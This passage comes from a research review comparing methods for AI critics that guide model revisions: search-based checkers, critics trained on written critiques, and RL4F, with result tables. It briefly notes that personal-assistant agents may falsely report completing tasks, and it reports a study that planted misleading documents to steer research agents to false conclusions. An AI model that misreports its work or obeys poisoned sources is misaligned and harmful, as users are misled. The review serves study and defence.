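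In one phase the systems used only extracts they found themselves, and in the other they also had passages the organisers had chosen as relevant. Each phase has 24 comparisons between a run with feedback and a run without, from three types of question, four rounds and two models per round.

| Extracts | Model | Feedback run better | Worse | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own search only | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 8 | 1 |
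| Own search only | o3-mini or o4-mini | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| With organisers' passages | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| With organisers' passages | o3-mini or o4-mini | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Ateia and Kruschwitz call the results mixed and saw no clear improvement from feedback overall. However, feedback from reasoning models seems to have helped when good evidence was available. With weaker extracts, the critic may have had nothing reliable to check against.

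However, the models also used feedback to revise their search queries, and the documents they found ranked worse than those of the paired run in six of eight cases. The search may therefore account for some of the losses with self-retrieved extracts. The rounds were small (17 yes/no questions in the first, judging by the scores), and the results were preliminary, before expert evaluation. The study also has no direct refinement run, so a second look at the extracts might explain the improvements.

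Gao and colleagues also ran *RARR* without its agreement model. The edit model got the same kind of evidence but had to revise the passage for every extract, whether or not the two conflicted. On factual passages, an automatic attribution score fell from 54.9 to 50.6 and similarity to the original text fell from 89.6 to 82.6, so deciding whether the evidence contradicted the text was useful in itself. In one case, the passage said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The extract said only that ships' ballast water is a major route for invasive species, but the edit model changed the currents to ballast water. On reasoning passages the result was less clear, because attribution rose slightly without the agreement model.

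*CRITIC* compares its method with ReAct, which searches before answering. ReAct's average F1 on the three sets of factual questions was 61.6, no better than the 62.1 that ChatGPT scored without searching. Applying *CRITIC* to the ReAct answers raised the average to 68.0. Access to a search engine was evidently not enough to raise the average, but the critic ran new searches, so its critiques also added new evidence. On HotpotQA, where ReAct had already helped a lot, applying *CRITIC* made no difference.

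A better test would compare the task model's outputs when it gets evidence and a written critique, the same evidence alone, or neither. For code, Xie and colleagues come close to this test by comparing raw test results with critiques written from those results.

### Newer critics with search and tools

By 2026, most of this work concerned *deep research agents*, which search the web over many steps before writing an answer or a report. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an agent's attempt averages 8.2 million tokens, too many for a model to reread. The critic, DeepVerifier, therefore summarizes the attempt step by step and looks for signs of known types of failure. Wan, Fang and colleagues had sorted 555 errors from earlier attempts into 13 types, and the largest group concerned finding sources. The critic then asks narrow questions, such as whether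 a certain source makes a certain claim, and a second agent looks up the answers. Finally, a judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4.

Wan and colleagues tested the parts of this process on answers to questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing. Their percentages correspond to 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones.

| Version | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | F1 |
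|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 | 73.17 |
| Narrow questions, but no look-ups | 6 | 0 | 25.00 |
| Look-ups, but no narrow questions | 20 | 3 | 61.54 |

Without look-ups, the critic missed six out of every seven wrong answers. Narrow questions made the look-ups more productive but also caused more false alarms. In a correction loop, those false alarms would make the agent redo about a fifth of its right answers.

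Wan and colleagues report that the loop still raised accuracy overall with capable closed models, by 8 to 11% on difficult parts of GAIA and 3 to 6% on a Chinese search benchmark. These are among the strongest recent results for revision with a search-based critic. But the judge is also told to suggest the correct answer if it was found during the checks. In those cases the agent only has to copy the answer, so the gain comes from the critic's research rather than its explanation of the error.

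*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents SAURON, a verifier for agents that act as personal assistants. Such an agent may report that it has completed a task when it hasn't, so SAURON accepts a claim only after checking it against its source. On 2,586 human-labelled criteria, it had the highest F1 of five verifiers with all eight underlying models. This is good evidence that SAURON can tell met criteria from unmet ones, but the test didn't involve revising the agents' work.

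A tool can also show the critic what the code produces. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), the critic looks at the finished web page instead of only reading the code. The paper credits the critic with most of the improvement because direct refinement raised one model's average score by only 1.5%, from 5.236 to 5.317. But direct refinement used neither the picture of the page nor the critique, so the picture alone might have been enough to produce the improvement.

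*ExecuCritic* (2026) tries to save time by running fewer programs. Its critic ranks a batch of candidate programs, and the system runs only the most promising ones. If they all fail, the system sends the critique of the highest-ranked failure back to the programming model, which writes a new batch.

### When the evidence doesn't help

Sometimes a search finds nothing relevant. RARR had trouble with claims such as "Video games require electricity", because few people write down anything so obvious, and the search returned pages on related topics. RARR tends to keep claims it can't support, including invented ones. *CRITIC*, by contrast, sometimes refused to answer for lack of evidence, which accounted for 12 of a sample of 100 HotpotQA answers marked wrong. Gou and colleagues considered another 49 of the 100 right, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the answer key was wrong. The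 fact-checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) has a separate label, "Unknown", for claims with too little evidence. In a correction loop, that label would let the task model mark a claim as unverified without deleting it or presenting it as confirmed.

Misleading sources are more dangerous because they can make a correct text wrong. One passage correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC from 1988. RARR retrieved a page promoting the series on MeTV, which shows reruns, and replaced NBC with MeTV.

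Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often false documents mislead research agents. They wrote documents that supported a false conclusion and placed them among the sources the agents could find. No report adopted the false conclusion without such a document, but an average of 54.7% did when one was present. Five models had screened the documents, and all five recognized each one as misleading when they checked it directly. Three of these models also powered the agents, which often didn't use this ability to spot false sources while working on another task.

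Zhu and colleagues tested a separate critic whose only job was to check the finished report. It searched for evidence on each claim and corrected the text, which reduced the number of false conclusions but did not eliminate them. The critic used the same model and the same contaminated sources as the original agent, so it could find the same false document and take it as confirmation.

Retrieved documents cannot settle errors in reasoning. In another of RARR's passages, the question is whether Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five. The passage says he has five fingers on each hand and therefore needs only one. RARR found that he has four and corrected the number, but kept the conclusion that one hand is enough. The revision was better attributed but contradicted itself. On yes/no questions of this kind, using the revised reasoning lowered answer accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage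 points across the three editing systems. To repair such a passage, the critic would have to update every later step that depends on the corrected fact.

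## Critics trained on written critiques

A search engine can't supply the judgement needed to notice that a conclusion no longer follows once a fact is corrected. One way to improve a critic's judgement is to train it on thousands of outputs paired with good critiques, so that it learns to write similar critiques.

### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a *reference critique* c, given the input x and the output y. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole critique is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

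log p_θ(c | x, y) = Σ_t log p_θ(c_t | x, y, c_1, ..., c_{t−1})

In the soap case, training raises the probability that the next word after "One cannot put soap in the" is "dispenser". The sum covers only the tokens of the critique, so the critic reads the faulty plan but this objective doesn't train it to write one.

The sum of log-probabilities gives every token the same weight, whether or not it matters for the repair. Take the critique "One cannot put soap in the dispenser without first opening it" and treat each of its 11 words as a token. Suppose one critic has learned the style of the references and gives ten of the words a probability of 0.9, but gives "dispenser" only 0.1 because it would usually write "dishwasher". Its sum is 10 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 = −3.4. Another critic gives "dispenser" 0.9 but would phrase the rest differently, so it gives the other ten words 0.5 each. Its sum is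 10 × ln 0.5 + ln 0.9 = −7.0. The first critic scores better, although it usually names the wrong object. With enough examples, training should raise all of these probabilities, but a critic can improve a lot by this measure by learning style alone.

### Where the reference critiques come from

The obvious source of written critiques is people. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI hired labelers to write questions about short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. A model answered each question with a short summary, and the labelers criticised the summaries, starting with the most serious problem. Each critique had to be specific and deal with a single problem, and the labelers added a severity rating and an improved summary. In one story, a king turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was "The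 answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

Researchers can also use critiques that people wrote for their own purposes. Akyürek and colleagues mention that Schick and colleagues (2022) used forum comments and Wikipedia edit histories. When a Wikipedia editor leaves a note with a change, the history contains the old text, a critique and a revision, at no cost to the researcher. But an editor who is making the change anyway has little reason to explain it fully.

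Another approach is to insert an error into a correct output, which makes the critique easy to write. For their sorting task, Akyürek and colleagues used a program to corrupt word lists in one of five ways, such as repeating or removing a word, and to add the matching critique. The program left most lists intact and paired them with the sentence "The list is correctly sorted", so the training data also included outputs that needed no correction.

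A simple program can't insert realistic bugs into ordinary code, so for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to add subtle bugs to Python code written by ChatGPT and to explain each one as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs difficult to find, but also unlike the mistakes that models make on their own. One version of the trained critic, CriticGPT, learned not to mention types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

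A stronger model can write the critiques instead. *CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) trained a critic with about 6 billion parameters on critiques by GPT-4. GPT-4 first critiqued each text by comparing it with a reference answer, then rewrote the critique without direct comparisons to that answer. The trained critic often has no reference answer, and without one the correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.56 to 0.37. Imitating a better-informed critic may therefore teach a model to make claims it can't check.

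*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) reports that training on critiques assembled from several models produced a better critic than training on critiques from any one of them. The gains levelled off beyond about 12,000 examples, and training on responses of mixed quality worked better than training on responses of uniform quality.

For mathematics, *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combined inserted errors with critiques from a stronger model. The researchers took problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems, and used Llama3-8B to produce wrong solutions in three ways: sampling solutions until one was wrong, restarting a correct solution from a middle step with more randomness, or telling the model to insert a certain kind of mistake and continue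 from there. GPT-4o then checked each solution step by step and explained the first error. It was given a correct solution for comparison and, except for the solutions from plain sampling, a hint about where the error began.

*CriticGen* relies on GPT-5 for almost all of its training data. For each question and answer, GPT-5 writes a rubric, then a score, a reason, a suggestion and an improved answer for each rubric item. An example stays in the dataset only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro give the same score.

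| Work | Who wrote the critiques | What the writer had besides the input and output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Paid labelers | Nothing | 15,277 on summaries |
| Akyürek and colleagues (sorting) | A program | The exact error | 40,000 |
| Ke and colleagues | GPT-4 | A good reference answer | 35,815 |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-4o | A correct solution, often with the place of the error | 76,321 |
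| *CriticGen* | GPT-5 | One scoring criterion at a time | 1,180,929 |

### Help for human reviewers

Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. both tested whether a trained critic helps people find faults. These tests provide little evidence about automatic revision, because they didn't have a model rewrite anything using the critiques.

Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight model-written critiques to choose from. With the critiques, they listed about 50% more flaws. Some labelers might have accepted false critiques, so the test included summaries in which another labeler had planted a subtle flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were not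 much worse than the rest.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT using ratings of model critiques rather than by having it imitate human explanations. Contractors inserted a bug, wrote an explanation of it, and then compared three model critiques with that explanation. They rated each critique on whether it caught the bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning then made highly rated critiques more probable. The contractors agreed with one another much more often when they had a known bug to look for.

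On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and an ordinary prompted ChatGPT caught substantially more than the human reviewers, who took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching it without the special training would take about 30 times as much computation in the initial training of the model. (They call this extrapolation naive.)

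A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly flagged that the code checks only how the path begins, so files in "/safedir2" would also pass. It also flagged that the function opens files only for reading, which isn't really a problem.

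McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but invent more of them. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value of λ is best. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and the resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. False comments are probably more harmful in an automatic system, which has no reviewer to delete them, because the task model may respond by breaking code that works.

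Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs correctly solved a hard competition problem, and critiques from an early critic of GPT-4's size did not help them significantly. The critic couldn't spot the bugs that mattered. The researchers suspect this was because they had generated many programs to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each program.

### Effect on revisions

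Saunders and colleagues also had their model revise its own summaries, either directly or using its own critiques. Critiques beat direct refinement only when the model wrote several and used the one it considered most likely to be helpful, which takes more computation. When direct refinement could also choose the best of eight attempts, it appeared to be the stronger method. The results were noisy, and small models improved little or not at all with either method. Akyürek and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the largest model improved more by direct refinement than by using its own critiques, but the results were less clear than that.

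One possible explanation is that a model can detect flaws that it can't describe, and that direct refinement may let it act on them without putting them into words. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. One used the model's estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's critiques, with people judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The estimates led to better choices, and the gap didn't narrow with larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, however, the critiques led to better choices.

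Ke and colleagues tested their critic on texts by ChatGPT. A critic commented on each text without seeing a reference answer, ChatGPT revised the text, and GPT-4 scored the result against a reference. These are the average scores overall and on three of the eight types of task:

| Source of critique | All texts | Open questions | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first output) | 6.385 | 7.000 | 6.160 | 5.318 |
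| ChatGPT | 6.300 | 6.762 | 5.760 | 5.045 |
| GPT-4 | 6.545 | 7.190 | 6.200 | 4.455 |
| Trained critic | 6.530 | 7.381 | 6.000 | 5.136 |

ChatGPT made its texts slightly worse by following its own critiques. The small trained critic raised the overall score almost as much as GPT-4 did, but lowered scores in mathematics and logic. Ke and colleagues found misleading comments on the reasoning in these failures.

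The differences are small, and the averages imply that the test had only about 200 texts, including 22 logic problems. GPT-4 both wrote the training critiques and scored the revisions, so part of the trained critic's success may come from having learned what GPT-4 scores highly. The experiment also has no direct refinement run.

The experiments by Xi and colleagues avoid the problem of a model judge, because mathematical answers are either right or wrong. In one example, the task was to count the positive integers x that satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. Llama3-8B rewrote the inequality as (x + 2)² < 16 and answered 5. The critique accepted the first step, marked the second as wrong and explained that the right-hand side should still be 20. The revision gave the correct answer, 2.

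Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 8,000 examples of revisions, then had it revise its solutions with different critics. The table below gives the results in percentages. They report accuracy and a "helpfulness" rate for wrong solutions. If that rate is the share of wrong solutions that became right, the correction and regression shares can be calculated from it.

| Critic | GSM8K accuracy | Correction share | Regression share | MATH accuracy | Correction share | Regression share |
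|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | – | – | 17.2 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Trained critic, 8B | 63.3 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 24.3 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Trained critic, 70B | 76.9 | 25.0 | 2.9 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 27.0 | 2.3 | 40.0 | 25.6 | 2.8 |

The trained 70-billion-parameter critic came close to GPT-4o on GSM8K, but less so on MATH. The 8-billion-parameter critic corrected more solutions than GPT-3.5 did on both datasets, but it also turned more correct solutions into wrong ones. On MATH, its critiques led the task model to change more than a third of its correct solutions to wrong ones, and final accuracy was slightly lower than with GPT-3.5. However, 75.7% of its verdicts on MATH were right, compared with 51.3% for GPT-3.5.

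Xi and colleagues also trained a version of the task model to revise its solutions without a critique, using the same revision examples with the critiques removed. This trained form of direct refinement reached 60.1% on GSM8K and 24.2% on MATH, so the smaller critic was about three points better on GSM8K and practically no better on MATH. The critic's advantage was larger when the model solved each problem five times and gave its most common answer, with scores of 75.4% against 67.2% on GSM8K and 30.7% against 26.1% on MATH.

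The larger critic did much better than this control, but it can presumably solve many of the problems itself and include the solutions in its critiques. The example critique for the inequality ends with the correct count, 2, so the task model could have copied the answer without following the explanation.

*CriticGen* uses supervised learning to train one model to write both the critique and the revised answer, using a rubric from a separate model. To find out what the written critique contributes, the paper compares four versions of this model, each trained to write different parts before the revision.

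| What the model writes | Answers improved (%) |
|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion, revision | 73.54 |
| Score, suggestion, revision | 60.48 |
| Score, reason, revision | 61.57 |
| Revision only | 62.35 |

The full version improved 11 percentage points more of the answers than the version that went straight to the revision. This is fairly good evidence that writing a critique first helps, though the extra text may also help by giving the model more room to reason. Oddly, leaving out only the reason or only the suggestion did slightly more harm than leaving out the whole critique. If each part helped by itself, the versions missing one part should have scored between the full version and the one with no critique. GPT-5 both wrote the training examples and judged the revisions, which raises the same concern as GPT-4's two roles in Ke and colleagues' experiment.

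### The limit of imitation

A critic can become much better at matching reference critiques without becoming much more useful. In *CriticGen*, training Qwen2.5-7B raised the F1 similarity between its suggestions and the reference suggestions from 0.48 to 0.73. The share of answers it improved rose only from 69.49% to 73.17%, and the share it made worse fell from 10.76% to 6.72%. A larger model, Ministral-3-14B, improved 73.79% of answers without training on these data, although its F1 was only 0.56. Xie and colleagues' supervised critic for programming problems also gave better verdicts after training, but the revised programs were no more accurate.

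People who write reference critiques don't know how a particular task model will respond to them. Akyürek and colleagues point out that these critiques may apply generally without being tailored to the model that has to use them. For example, a critique might say that soap can't go into the dispenser "without first opening it". A person would know where the missing step belongs, but a weaker task model might add "open dispenser" at the end of the plan. A better critique for that model would be "Insert 'open dispenser' before step 3", but supervised training makes the human's wording more probable and other wordings, including this one, less probable.

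Imitation also limits the range of critiques a critic is likely to write. Saunders and colleagues note that their model is unlikely to produce a critique that no labeler would have written. It therefore has little chance of discovering an unusual wording that works well with a given task model.

Xi and colleagues partly deal with this by testing the references before training. They gave each critique to Llama3-8B, had it revise the solution ten times, and kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were right. The remaining references have therefore helped the model that will use them revise correctly. But the training objective treats a critique that led to four correct revisions the same as one that led to ten. Critiques that give away the answer are also more likely to pass the filter, since the task model only needs to copy it.

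## The 2023 comparison of all three approaches

A critic can also learn from what the task model does with its critiques. Akyürek and colleagues trained one this way and called the method RL4F (Reinforcement Learning for Feedback). They compared it with a supervised critic, retrieved critiques and prompting, using the same initial outputs for each. The work appeared in July 2023 and its models are obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest, but anyone repeating the comparison would still face most of its weak points.

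### How the critic learns

The task model is GPT-3 (code-davinci-002), which stays fixed throughout. The critic starts as T5-large, a general text model with 770 million parameters. For each task, Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy of T5-large to imitate reference critiques. They then trained that copy further with PPO (proximal policy optimization), using a reward computed from GPT-3's revisions. PPO raises the probability of critiques that received more reward than expected and lowers it for those that received less.

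PPO learns to estimate the expected reward alongside the critic. It also limits how much each update can change the critic, and the reward includes a penalty for moving far from the supervised critic's word choices. Without such limits, the critic could start producing strings that steer GPT-3 but mean nothing to a reader. Akyürek and colleagues saw little sign of this, and nearly all the critiques for planning and sorting were grammatical.

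For plans and summaries, the reward R is the mean of the revision's three ROUGE scores. For sorting, it is based on the edit distance d between the revised list and the correct one, counted in whole words:

R = 1 − d / (length of the longer list)

Take the list *mug, greek, book, house*, for which the initial output is *book, greek, house* and the critique is "The word mug is missing." The reward depends on what GPT-3 does next:

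| GPT-3's revision | Edit distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| book, greek, house, mug | 0 | 1 − 0/4 = 1 |
| book, greek, house (unchanged) | 1 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 |
| mug, book, greek, house | 2 | 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 |

If GPT-3 tends to put missing words at the front, this true critique earns 0.5. The false critique "The list is correctly sorted" would earn 0.75, because GPT-3 would leave the list unchanged. A critique saying that *mug* belongs at the end might earn 1, but the critic can only learn this if it happens to try that wording.

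### The three tasks

| Task | Training examples | Validation | Test | Worked examples in GPT-3's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (*INTERSCRIPT*) | 253 | 45 | 169 | 3 |
| Summaries that answer a question about a text | 14,230 | 1,150 | 2,658 | 1 |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 40,000 for imitation, then 10,000 for PPO | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 |

The summaries and their critiques came from Saunders and colleagues. The lists for the sorting task have 3 to 12 words, drawn from a lexicon of about 43,000. During imitation training, the critic received lists prepared by a program, most of them sorted correctly and the rest altered to contain one error each. During PPO, it received GPT-3's attempts, some of which contained several errors.

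In the planning task, GPT-3 writes one edit that inserts, removes or moves a step, rather than rewriting the plan. A program can then apply the edit. The planning scores almost certainly compare this edit with a reference edit, because the average ROUGE-1 was only 40.7 out of 100 with human critiques, whereas even the faulty soap plan had a mean ROUGE of 88 against the correct plan.

An edit can get a high ROUGE score without fixing the plan. One plan for riding the bus went straight from locking the front door to riding the bus, which was step 8. The critic wrote, "You have to be at the bus stop before you can ride it." GPT-3's edit was "Insert 'walk to the bus stop' after 8", which puts the walk after the ride. If the reference edit was the same but with "before" instead of "after", seven of the eight words match and the mean ROUGE is 0.82, so the critic would get most of the reward.

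### Results

These are the planning results. ROUGE and BERTScore are out of 100, while BLEURT has no fixed scale and can be negative.

| Source of critique | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEURT | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | 15.8 | 0.9 | 15.5 | −1.07 | 86.97 |
| Supervised critic | 19.4 | 0.5 | 18.5 | −1.02 | 86.99 |
| MemPrompt (retrieved) | 16.9 | 1.9 | 16.7 | −1.18 | 87.45 |
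| RL4F | 22.1 | 0.9 | 21.3 | −0.92 | 87.23 |
| Gold critiques | 40.7 | 6.8 | 39.1 | −0.69 | 89.56 |

And these are the results for summaries:

| Source of critique | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEURT | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | 54.3 | 46.0 | 50.9 | 0.09 | 93.1 |
| Supervised critic | 53.2 | 46.4 | 50.7 | 0.06 | 92.9 |
| MemPrompt (retrieved) | 48.8 | 40.4 | 45.6 | 0.09 | 91.9 |
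| RL4F | 55.1 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 0.10 | 93.6 |
| Gold critiques | 58.3 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 0.22 | 94.2 |

For sorting, Akyürek and colleagues also reported the score of the initial outputs:

| Source of critique | Exact match (%) | Mean of 1 − normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial outputs) | 63.7 | 0.91 |
| Direct refinement | 65.9 | 0.92 |
| Supervised critic | 38.9 | 0.82 |
| MemPrompt (retrieved) | 57.8 | 0.89 |
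| RL4F | 66.1 | 0.92 |
| Gold critiques | 75.9 | 0.94 |

RL4F scored highest among the automatic sources on most measures. In their abstract, Akyürek and colleagues summarise this as relative improvements of up to 10%, but that figure is hard to find in the tables. On planning, RL4F's ROUGE-1 score was 14% higher than the supervised critic's and 40% higher than direct refinement's. These scores are low, so the percentages aren't very informative.

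A more useful figure is the share of the distance between direct refinement and gold critiques that RL4F covers:

(RL4F − direct refinement) / (gold − direct refinement)

For ROUGE-1 on planning this is (22.1 − 15.8)/(40.7 − 15.8), or about 25%. For ROUGE-1 on summaries it is 20%, and for exact match on sorting it is 2%. The result depends heavily on the metric, however:

| Metric | Gap closed on planning (%) | Gap closed on summaries (%) |
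|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 25 | 20 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0 | 51 |
| ROUGE-L | 25 | 35 |
| BLEURT | 39 | 8 |
| BERTScore | 10 | 45 |

The learned critic recovered some of the benefit of a human critique, but these figures don't show whether it was a tenth or a half. On planning, RL4F beat direct refinement by 6.3 ROUGE-1 points, of which the supervised critic had already gained 3.6. On summaries, the supervised critic scored slightly below direct refinement on most metrics, so imitating thousands of human critiques did no better than a fixed request to improve the answer.

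Reinforcement learning made the largest difference on sorting, where RL4F beat the supervised critic by 27.2 points. But the supervised critic had reduced the number of correct lists by 248, so it must have led GPT-3 to spoil at least 248 of the 637 that were initially right. For one list of twelve words that was already in order, RL4F's critique was "The list is correctly sorted," while the supervised critic flagged "melted" as out of place, and GPT-3 moved the word and broke the order.

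Much of the 27-point gain may therefore come from learning to leave lists unchanged. A critic that always approved the list would presumably have kept exact match at about 63.7%, only 2.4 points below RL4F. Akyürek and colleagues don't report correction and regression shares, which would show how much of the gain came from fixing wrong lists and how much from no longer breaking correct ones.

GPT-3's ability to apply critiques also limited the results. Akyürek and colleagues write that it responded very well to gold critiques, but it still got 24.1% of the lists wrong with them. In one sample, GPT-3 had replaced "unjust" with "injustice". The RL4F critic pointed out this error, but GPT-3 left "injustice" in the list.

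### What the baselines tested

The main prompting baseline was direct refinement, which used the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." The worked examples in its prompt showed that some outputs need no repair, so GPT-3 could leave an output unchanged. Direct refinement isn't a prompted critic, because no model writes down what is wrong with the output. For planning and summaries, the comparison therefore covers learned critiques, retrieved critiques and no critique.

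Akyürek and colleagues tested real self-critique only on sorting, in an appendix. GPT-3 critiqued its own list and then revised it, and exact match fell from about 64% to 21.6%. When text-davinci-002, another version of GPT-3, wrote both the critiques and the revisions, exact match fell only to 58.6%.

The self-critique prompt was poor, which weakens those figures as evidence against self-critique. It gave GPT-3 the sorted list without the original words, so GPT-3 could not notice that "mug" was missing or that "injustice" should have been "unjust". The trained critic read both lists. One of the three worked examples in the prompt also gave wrong feedback, saying that "whimsical" should come at the end of a list that contained "zestful". Kamoi and colleagues ask for strong feedback prompts in tests that report failure, and this prompt doesn't meet that standard. The results do show that bad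 critiques can do great harm, since GPT-3 must have spoiled at least 66% of the lists it had sorted correctly.

The retrieval baseline also differed from the original MemPrompt, which can use a trained model to guess what a new question means before searching its store of users' clarifications. Akyürek and colleagues considered this step redundant for tasks like summarisation, where the question is always clear. They replaced it with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

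That choice is reasonable for these tasks, but the tasks are poorly suited to retrieval. GPT-3 correctly interprets the instruction to sort a list. Its errors concern particular words, and a stored critique such as "The word house is repeated" is useless for a list without *house*. The 5.9-point drop in exact match under MemPrompt is therefore unsurprising. A fairer test of retrieval would include a task with recurring misunderstandings, like those Madaan and colleagues designed MemPrompt to address.

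For sorting, Akyürek and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 directly on the task. It reached 55.3%, and they conclude that RL4F does better while training far fewer parameters. But they fine-tuned the original davinci model from 2020 instead of code-davinci-002, which scored 63.7% without fine-tuning. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the difference between the two models.

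### How much the margins mean

On sorting, the scores of 66.1% and 65.9% differ by two lists in 1,000. That gap would appear if RL4F and direct refinement gave different results on only ten lists, with one method doing better on six and the other on four. The critic also samples its critiques with some randomness, so a second run could easily reverse the order.

Repeating the process helped RL4F slightly. Akyürek and colleagues applied critique and revision to the same lists several times, including those that were already correct. Up to seven more lists became correct, a gain of less than one percentage point. Repeated direct refinement gained nothing and occasionally scrambled a correct list. RL4F's critic apparently stopped suggesting changes once a list was correct, which matters when revision is repeated.

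For planning, Akyürek and colleagues report standard deviations over five runs. They are 1.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points for the supervised critic's ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 for RL4F's. RL4F's 2.7-point lead in ROUGE-1 is convincing if the main scores are averages over those runs, and less so if each comes from a single run. The 0.4-point difference in ROUGE-2 could well be noise. They report no deviations for direct refinement or MemPrompt, or for the other two tasks. The deviations also don't measure how much the scores depend on which 169 plans were in the test set.

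MemPrompt beat RL4F on two of the planning metrics, ROUGE-2 (1.9 against 0.9) and BERTScore (87.45 against 87.23). Akyürek and colleagues attribute this to seven test examples that were nearly identical to training examples, for instance with "noodle" changed to "food". They say MemPrompt did exceedingly well on these and failed on the rest. This could explain the ROUGE-2 gap, since scoring 24 points more on each of the seven would raise the average over 169 cases by 1.0.

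Whether the seven cases are a flaw in the test depends on the intended use. Success on near-duplicates shouldn't count as evidence that a method can handle new plans. But retrieval is meant for requests that closely resemble earlier ones, and a deployed system may get many of them. The seven cases suggest that retrieval works well when a close match exists, and the other 162 suggest that close matches were rare in this test.

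ROUGE was also both the reward and one of the metrics on two of the tasks. A critic trained to raise ROUGE will probably raise it, whether or not readers would find the revisions better. BLEURT and BERTScore are a partial check, because the training didn't reward them. RL4F's BLEURT lead on planning is the best sign of a more general improvement, but its lead on summaries is 0.01. All of these metrics measure similarity to a reference, and no human judges compared the revisions.

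The sample summaries give some reason for concern. In one story, a student named Jeffery wants to ask out a woman named Summer. The initial summary reversed the roles and said Summer lacked the courage to ask him. RL4F's critique was that the summary should mention Jeffery not knowing how to ask her. GPT-3 added a sentence about this but left the wrong one in place, so the summary now described each of them as too shy to ask the other. The added sentence may well have raised the summary's ROUGE score.

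Many other RL4F critiques of summaries were repetitive or generic, such as "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed." This gives GPT-3 hardly more information than "Improve the answer," which would explain why the critic outperformed direct refinement by so little on this task.

Akyürek and colleagues commented on four sample plans. By their account, three of the RL4F critiques identified a useful change, but only one led to the right edit. Four samples are too few to generalise from, but they fit the other evidence that GPT-3 often failed to carry out a good critique. A newer task model might have made better use of the same critic. Critic size also seems to have mattered. Among critics with 60 million to 770 million parameters, planning scores rose with size under RL4F but not under supervised training alone.

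In the sorting task, GPT-3 got more than a third of the short lists wrong. A current model would presumably get nearly all of them right, leaving few errors for a critic to correct. The gaps in the 2023 tables therefore can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

### The closest later comparisons

No later study appears to have compared all three sources of critiques on the same initial outputs. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, from September 2026, still treats the comparison as open. It lists critique training and stored textual memory among the approaches its method should be compared with, and does not claim that its method is generally better.

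The nearest equivalent is *SAMULE* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning requests with budgets and other constraints. An agent makes a plan, and if the plan fails, the agent receives a written reflection and tries again, with up to four attempts. The agent is always a Claude model, and only the source of the reflections changes.

| Source of reflections | Plans passed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Plans passed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) |
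|---|---|---|
| None | 4.44 | 9.44 |
| Prompted (Reflexion) | 5.56 | 16.67 |
| Stored lessons on each type of error | 9.44 | 18.89 |
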